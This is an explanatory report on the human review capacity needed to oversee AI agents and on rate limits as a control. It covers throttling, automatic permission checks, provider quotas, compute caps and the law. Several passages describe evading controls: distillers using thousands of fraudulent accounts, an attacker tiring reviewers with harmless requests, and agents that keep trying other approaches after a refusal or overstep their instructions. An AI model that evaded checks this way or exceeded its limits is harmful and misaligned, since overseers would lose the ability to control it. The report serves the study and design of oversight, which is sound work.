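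*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in public software projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. But the agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, it would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. The same reviewers did not become more lenient towards code written by people, which fits either explanation.

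Reviewers report doing less careful work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 47% said they now fell short more often of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Asked whether reviewing left them more mentally drained than before, 56% agreed and 24% disagreed. Only 9% of those invited took part, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

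The effect on defects is less clear. At the company with the doubling target, the share of changes developers later had to undo did not rise. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has found more problems among its customers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Faros' 2025 data linked high AI use to a 91% increase in review time and 9% more bugs. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on 22,000 developers, found a 54% increase in bugs per developer and a median review time five times as long. Faros' later update, *The AI code quality mirage*, found a 43.9% increase in bugs per pull request, so the increase wasn't just a result of developers producing more.

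Developers undo a change only when they notice something wrong with it, so the first company could have had hidden defects. Faros's figures don't separate the effect of hasty review from the effect of worse code. The evidence that overload makes reviews shallower is much stronger than the evidence on how much damage shallower reviews do.

### Setting a pace for agents

Reid and colleagues propose reviewer-capacity thresholds, which set the most work each reviewer should get in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds a threshold, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

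Adding delay reduces the reviewers' load only if the agents stop and wait. Suppose 30 agents each work for an hour and then ask for approval before continuing. Together they send at most 30 requests an hour. If the system makes each agent wait an extra hour before its next task, they send at most 15. But if the agents do other work while they wait, the reviewers still receive the same 30 requests an hour, only later.

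To set the threshold, a company needs to know at what request rate reviewers start missing errors. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long each review takes and how often reviewers overrule the agent, and planting errors to see how many they catch. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors at 10 requests an hour but 60% at 20, the threshold should be nearer 10, even if there is no backlog at 20. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance.

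An hourly cap can still stop an agent at the wrong moment. It might let the agent make an important choice unchecked, then interrupt routine work. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes speed, the output per unit of time, from pace, how that speed varies over time. It proposes deliberate pacing, or adjusting when and how agents proceed so that people can oversee them.

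In their example, an agent chooses an outside software component and immediately builds and tests several parts of a program around it. A developer who dislikes the component would have to throw away much of that work. If the agent had paused after making the choice, changing it would have taken almost no work. But if the agent pauses too early, the developer may not yet know enough to decide, and each interruption takes time and attention.

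Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding friction at important decisions. A reviewer might have to write down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change it. They also recommend compulsory breaks and rotating people between tasks. They note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so a company's staff might look for ways around the friction.

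None of these proposals has had a proper trial with people supervising agents. Reid and colleagues offer a framework, and Mitchell and colleagues list ideas, some borrowed from research on other automated systems. Reichel and colleagues base their case on 20 sources about slow software development, most of which assume that people write the code themselves, and they have not yet run the experiments they describe. Besanson tested throttling in a simulation of purchasing with no human reviewers. Throttling cut breaches of a spending-type limit by 89.5% compared with a system without it. This shows that software can enforce a limit, but not that people review more carefully when agents are slowed.

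### Reviewing fewer actions instead

A company can also reduce reviewers' work without slowing its agents. Suppose its agents propose 400 actions a day, its staff can properly check 100, and one action in ten is risky.

| Rule | Actions carried out | Decisions for people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle the agents | up to 100 | 100 | Three-quarters of the work doesn't get done |
| Review only risky actions | up to 400 | 40 | Nobody sees a risky action that the software labels safe |
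| Review in batches of ten | up to 400 | 40, each longer | One bad action is easier to overlook among nine good ones |
| Let an AI check everything | nearly 400 | a few | People rarely see what the AI misses |

Reviewing only risky or irreversible actions makes good use of people's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds, mostly harmless. The second formally oversees more actions but is more likely to approve a malicious one. The paper supports this with modelling, not a study of human reviewers. Companies can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, and approve its actions there automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. This approach works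 only if the company has set up the sandbox correctly.

Batch review lets people judge related actions together. It suits changes that they can still undo, such as edits to a draft, but not payments that have already gone out. Approving a plan in advance also lets people judge related actions together, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently think harder about plans, though many of them may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

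AI review has the best test results. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Having the testers check every command as well would have raised the total to only 943. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the automatic check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, because something is probably wrong by then.

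Removing one bottleneck can overload the next. Anthropic reports that business customers using the automatic check produce about 25% more pull requests, and someone has to review the extra ones. In Newman and colleagues' survey, most people who used AI for code review said it made their reviews better and faster, but they had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The tools may still help, since people with the heaviest loads may have been the most likely to use them.

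Throttling's one advantage over these alternatives is that it doesn't depend on recognising danger. An attacker who controls an agent could send hundreds of harmless requests to tire the reviewer before sending a harmful one. A cap limits this, although the attacker could use up the allowance and hold up legitimate work. For most companies, it makes sense to filter out harmless actions first and then cap those that still need human review.

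### When a delay helps

Waiting doesn't improve anyone's understanding of what an agent is doing. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments became fewer and shorter. The extra hours were probably spent waiting in the queue rather than reading.

Reichel and colleagues accept that having a person involved is not enough, but argue that a pause can be useful when the person has enough information to judge the decision and can still change it. Suppose an agent issues a command to delete a customer database, and the software holds the command for ten minutes. The delay may prevent a disaster if the reviewer can cancel the command and sees that it will erase 40,000 records with no backup, but it won't help a reviewer who sees only a line of code. Somebody also has to use the time to check, as with a shopping agent's pause before payment.

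Reviewers may need more than the power to refuse a single request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended boundary. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, take away its access to tools and reverse its actions. Managers also have to let reviewers use these powers, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of approved changes has a reason not to use them.

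### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, or decide not to use the system at all. The Act also calls for them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

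Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, or how quickly a system may produce them. Besanson argues that the word "effectively" implies such a limit, because oversight is not effective if it comes after an action has become irreversible. On this reading, a company would have to show that its reviewers can usually answer in time. If they can't, it would have to slow its agents, add staff or block some actions. This interpretation seems sensible, but Besanson acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to turn the Act's wording into operating rules.

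The EU AI Act's human oversight rules won't apply to many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in the administration of justice or to decide access to education, and that many agents fall outside this category. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The paper considers the oversight rules poorly suited to agents even where they apply, because companies use agents so that people don't have to follow each step.

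## Rate limits at AI companies: enforcement and evasion

A company that slows its own agents usually adds a second limit to the one its AI provider already enforces. Providers cap how many requests a customer can send per minute and how much text their models will read and write in that time. These quotas are much too high to hold a model to human pace, and customers can get around them by opening more accounts.

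### Current quotas

The table gives the standard limits in late 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models, taken from each company's *Rate limits*. Both companies sort customers into tiers with different limits. Anthropic moves customers to a higher tier based on their record of use, and OpenAI does so once they have bought enough credit.

| Tier | Credit bought to qualify | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
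|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | $200,000 |
| OpenAI Build | $5 | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

Even Anthropic's Start tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute, or about 75,000 words, as much as 310 people can read in that time. The monthly spending cap of $500 is tighter. Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, costs $50 per million output tokens, so $500 buys 10 million tokens, which a customer generating tokens at the full rate would use up in 100 minutes.

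Those 10 million tokens are still enough for 37,500 messages of 200 words. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists output from GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, cheap model, at $2.40 per million tokens, so the same $500 would buy about 780,000 such messages, not counting the cost of the instructions. A spending cap also allows more output whenever prices fall.

Both companies also limit how quickly a customer's use can grow. Anthropic's ramp limit is the customer's highest recent use per minute plus a fixed step. If, hypothetically, the peak were 100,000 tokens a minute and the step were 50,000, a customer would need eight minutes to reach 500,000. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so getting to 40 million takes more than two hours.

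A ramp limit slows a program that suddenly starts sending far more than usual but doesn't affect a steady heavy user, so it could be a useful safeguard for AI agents. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's batch service, where a customer can submit 100,000 requests at once and collect the answers later.

### Capacity, billing and abuse

Anthropic says it sets rate limits to reduce misuse, manage capacity, prevent accidental overspending and share resources fairly. OpenAI gives similar reasons, and its example of abuse is someone flooding its servers to disrupt the service. OpenAI leaves much of the job of protecting other people to the developers who build on its models. It advises them to cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly use, and to consider offering automated social media posting only to trusted customers.

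In practice, capacity seems to matter most in setting rate limits. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports that Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute in May 2026. By December the Start tier allowed at least 1,000 for every model on Anthropic's list, although new customers may begin on an evaluation tier with lower limits. Anthropic announced one of its increases alongside a deal for more computing power from SpaceX. Nothing suggests that a thousand requests a minute had become less harmful to others by then.

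Providers can also lower the limit for one customer. Ansari writes that Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate the access of customers who break its rules. Throttling is the mildest of these steps and the easiest to reverse, so it suits cases where the company suspects misuse but could be wrong. Anthropic hasn't fully published its criteria for choosing between the steps, and outsiders can't tell how often it throttles customers.

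Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, at $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also offers up to 2.5 times the normal speed, and promises that GPT-5.6 Sol will write more than 80 tokens a second at least 99% of the time. In August 2026 it began offering selected customers up to 750 tokens a second, or about 34,000 words a minute, according to its *Ultrafast mode preview*.

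Anthropic charges half the standard price for batch processing, which suits customers who can wait. This sensibly spreads the load on its computers, but it does nothing to discourage bulk persuasion or spam, because someone drafting next week's messages can wait until tomorrow. Providers also earn more when customers use more. Like the exchanges in Aoyagi's model, they set the limits and profit from selling ways to get past them.

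### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

The best-documented evasion of AI providers' controls involves distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

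That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. At 50 requests a minute, an account could send that many in under 14 minutes, so a per-minute limit was hardly an obstacle. A quota on each account's total use would have had to be below 670 exchanges to make a difference, which is less than many honest programmers need. Use per account varied widely. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

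The developers bought much of their access from resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the resellers get around this by running large networks of accounts and replacing any that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. Besides avoiding quotas, using many accounts hid where the requests came from and maintained access when Anthropic banned some of the accounts.

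The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described a wider version of the same trade in a joint advisory in September 2026. They accused six Chinese companies of spreading requests over several American providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and of switching automatically to another route when one was blocked. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. A provider that sees only its own traffic can't limit a company's total use. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the American government already has the tools to act against the resellers.

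Anthropic's response in February relied on recognising the copying. It built software to detect suspicious patterns and coordinated accounts, shared information with other companies, and checked some new customers more carefully. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for data analysis from hundreds of accounts suggest copying, even if each request looks harmless on its own. Unlike a rate limit, this approach requires examining what customers ask for.

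Detecting copying seems to have worked better than rate limits, though the figures come from Anthropic itself. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copied by around 90 to 99%. The estimate can't include copying that Anthropic fails to notice. Even a 99% cut in 16 million exchanges would leave 160,000, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. OpenAI also faced a new campaign, which began in early July 2026 and tried to extract the private reasoning OpenAI's models produce before they answer, according to its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

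### Ansari's ratings

Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor or restrict AI models in use, and rated the readiness of each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Rate limiting got the highest rating, which means only that a major provider already uses the technology. All four providers in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) use rate limits. The rating doesn't measure whether the limits are low enough to prevent harm.

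Ansari separately rates how well each measure would work against different opponents. These are users, who send requests to somebody else's system, and deployers, who run a model as a service, each with low, medium or state-level resources. The table compares rate limiting with two other measures.

| Opponent | Rate limiting | Filtering outputs | Checking identity and logging requests |
|---|---|---|---|
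| User, low resources | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| User, medium resources | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| User, state-level | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Deployer, low resources | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Deployer, medium resources | Partial | Inadequate | Partial |
| Deployer, state-level | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |

Ansari rates none of the twenty measures adequate against a state-level deployer, and only three, including rate limiting, partly effective. Ansari argues that rate limiting has some effect because such an operator must still go through a commercial platform to reach a large scale. This is hard to accept, because a government with its own data centre and a copy of a model needs no outside platform. Ansari rates filtering and identity checks inadequate against such a government for that same reason.

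Ansari's rating of rate limiting for state-level users is also doubtful. It is higher than the rating for identity checks, yet rate limiting depends on those checks and should work no better than they do. The copying of Claude suggests that well-funded companies, and therefore states, can get enough accounts to make a quota almost irrelevant.

These ratings are one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but with so few ratings, changing one would move the score by about 0.13. The ratings against different opponents matter more here, and nobody checked them independently. Ansari gathered the evidence on providers by searching their documentation for keywords, which can show that rate limits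 exist but not how well they work.

### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models have no provider to enforce a quota, so only the hardware limits their output. A machine that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 6.5 million words a day, enough for 32,000 messages of 200 words. Distillation can make this worse. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all released open-weight models, so abilities copied from Claude may end up in models that no company can throttle.

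A limit set by the platform that receives the output works whatever model the sender uses. An email provider that lets new accounts contact 20 strangers a day doesn't need to know whether a person, Claude or a downloaded model wrote the messages. It also counts only the messages that people send. To an AI provider, 10 million tokens could be a large software project or 37,500 political messages, and it can't see which of those messages anyone sends.

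The earlier problems with accounts still apply, and a sender can also spread messages over many platforms. An agent that posts ten comments on each of 1,000 websites publishes 10,000 comments, but each site receives only ten. Sites could share information about senders, but this would expose honest people's activity too. Some harmful work also involves no receiving platform. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to look for flaws in a copy of some software sends nothing to anyone until the attack begins.

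### A cap on computing speed

A government could try to regulate privately run models through the chips they run on. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes this mainly to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Software is easy to copy and send across borders, but AI chips are expensive, hard to make and easy to count. They could also contain security features like those that make a stolen phone useless to the thief.

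Two of the features Aguirre describes are forms of rate limit. With metered inference, a chip's owner gets permission for a certain amount of computation and has to ask again when it runs out, much as with a quota. A speed limit would stop a model from running faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The essay would also cap the training of any one model at 10²⁷ operations.

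About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, could reach the cap of 10²⁰ operations per second at full speed. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵, so the cap would allow roughly 100,000 brains' worth of computation. A cap on training alone would still let developers make a model more capable by having it compute for longer on each problem.

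This cap is much too high to help with spam or overloaded reviewers. A model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. With 100 billion parameters in use, that is 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the cap allows

10²⁰ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second,

or nearly two million 200-word messages every second. Anyone who wanted to use the same machinery against mass persuasion would need a far lower number, which would also stop most ordinary businesses that use AI.

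Even for its intended purpose, the cap would weaken over time. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, and says that the computation needed to run one is falling even faster. Even at the slower rate, an operator could get 243 times as much output from the same 10²⁰ operations after five years. The governments enforcing the cap would have to keep lowering it, against the wishes of everyone whose business operated just below it.

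They would also have to decide what counts as one system. Aguirre suggests letting each chip connect only to an approved list of others, which would keep clusters from growing too large. But ten clusters below the cap could still cooperate by exchanging ordinary text, which needs very little bandwidth. Chips already sold without the new features would remain outside the scheme for years.

Another objection is political, because whoever issues the permissions can turn off anyone's model by withholding them. This power would help stop a system that is out of control, but a government could also use it against a newspaper or an opposition party if it dislikes what they do with their computers. Ansari cites similar concerns about privacy and concentrated power in earlier research on governing AI through computing hardware.

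### Authority to impose a limit

Existing AI laws give regulators little basis for limiting output rates. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a now-revoked US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Ansari points out that neither threshold counts the computation a model uses once it is running. A regulator that wanted to limit requests or messages would probably need a new law, or a persuasive argument that an existing law already covers such limits.

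With such a law, a country could fairly easily require limits from providers that operate or sell there, because the technology is in place. Ansari considers rate limiting a main tool for national regulators and cloud platforms, but only a supporting one for treaties and voluntary industry agreements. Choosing the number would be the hard part, because providers now set limits separately for each model and customer and change them within months, while a legislature might take years to amend a figure written into law.

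### Free speech and limits on volume

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government but not private companies. Anthropic can therefore set almost any quota, while Congress might have to defend the same quota in court.

Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that the government may require some friction, or design features that slow people down online. They compare such rules to limits on when, where and how people may speak in public places. Courts generally uphold these limits if they apply regardless of the speech's content, are narrowly tailored to an important public interest and leave people other good ways to communicate. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park.

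A delay fits this argument better than a quota. A law that holds every automated post for ten minutes still lets people say everything they want to, while a quota stops them from saying some of it. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, partly because a candidate who can spend less can also say less. A court is more likely to reject a quota than a delay, even though the quota is the rule that would help against flooding.

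A narrow quota would have a better chance in court. A cap on automated messages to people who haven't asked for them protects those people's attention and still lets the sender publish on a website. A court would probably find a cap on how many words anyone may write with AI much too broad, because it would also affect novels, private letters and homework.

The government could argue that a machine's output isn't speech at all. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech. That argument would not resolve the case of someone who uses AI to write to voters, because that person is clearly speaking. European courts would instead ask whether a restriction was necessary and proportionate, which would also favour narrow rules.

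### Moving to another country

A limit in one country gives heavy users a reason to move their work to another, much as some fast traders seem to have left Eurex when it introduced its delay. Moving is even easier with AI, because a customer in Paris will hardly notice that a chatbot's answer comes from Singapore, whereas a delay of a few hundredths of a second would ruin a trading strategy. Ansari notes that the customer, the provider, the data centre and the chip maker may all be in different countries. Aguirre makes the same point about outright bans and concludes that they have to be international.

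Governments could also be reluctant to impose rate limits first if they expect to lose data-centre investment to other countries. They can avoid some of this competition by regulating the output that reaches their residents, wherever the model runs. A French rule on automated messages to French phone numbers could apply equally to senders using computers in Paris and Singapore. France would still need a way to punish senders abroad, or a domestic phone company that could enforce the limit.

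### Who should be exempt

Any general limit would need exceptions. A deaf person who relies on AI captions needs them immediately and for as long as people keep talking, so a two-second delay or a daily quota would shut that person out of conversations. A city warning 200,000 residents about a flood would need 20 minutes under a cap of 10,000 messages a minute and nearly seven days under a cap of 20 a minute.

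An exemption can make a law vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a town's rules on outdoor signs because they treated signs differently depending on their content. Exempting "emergency information" from a rate limit could cause the same problem, since an official would have to read a message to decide whether it qualified. It would be safer to exempt public emergency services as senders, or captioning as a technical function, because neither exemption depends on the content of the message. But a volunteer group that noticed a flood before the emergency services did would still be subject to the limit and have to wait.

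Defensive security is the hardest case, because defenders and attackers do much the same work. Suppose a company has to check 10,000 software components after researchers discover a new kind of flaw. If its AI were limited to 20 checks an hour, the job would take about three weeks. An attacker with an open-weight model could ignore the limit and would need to find only one vulnerable component.

Registered security teams could get a higher limit, as busy traders do in India. But criminals would then try to register as security teams. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its programme for security researchers was among the routes copiers had exploited most to get fraudulent accounts, along with accounts for education and start-ups.
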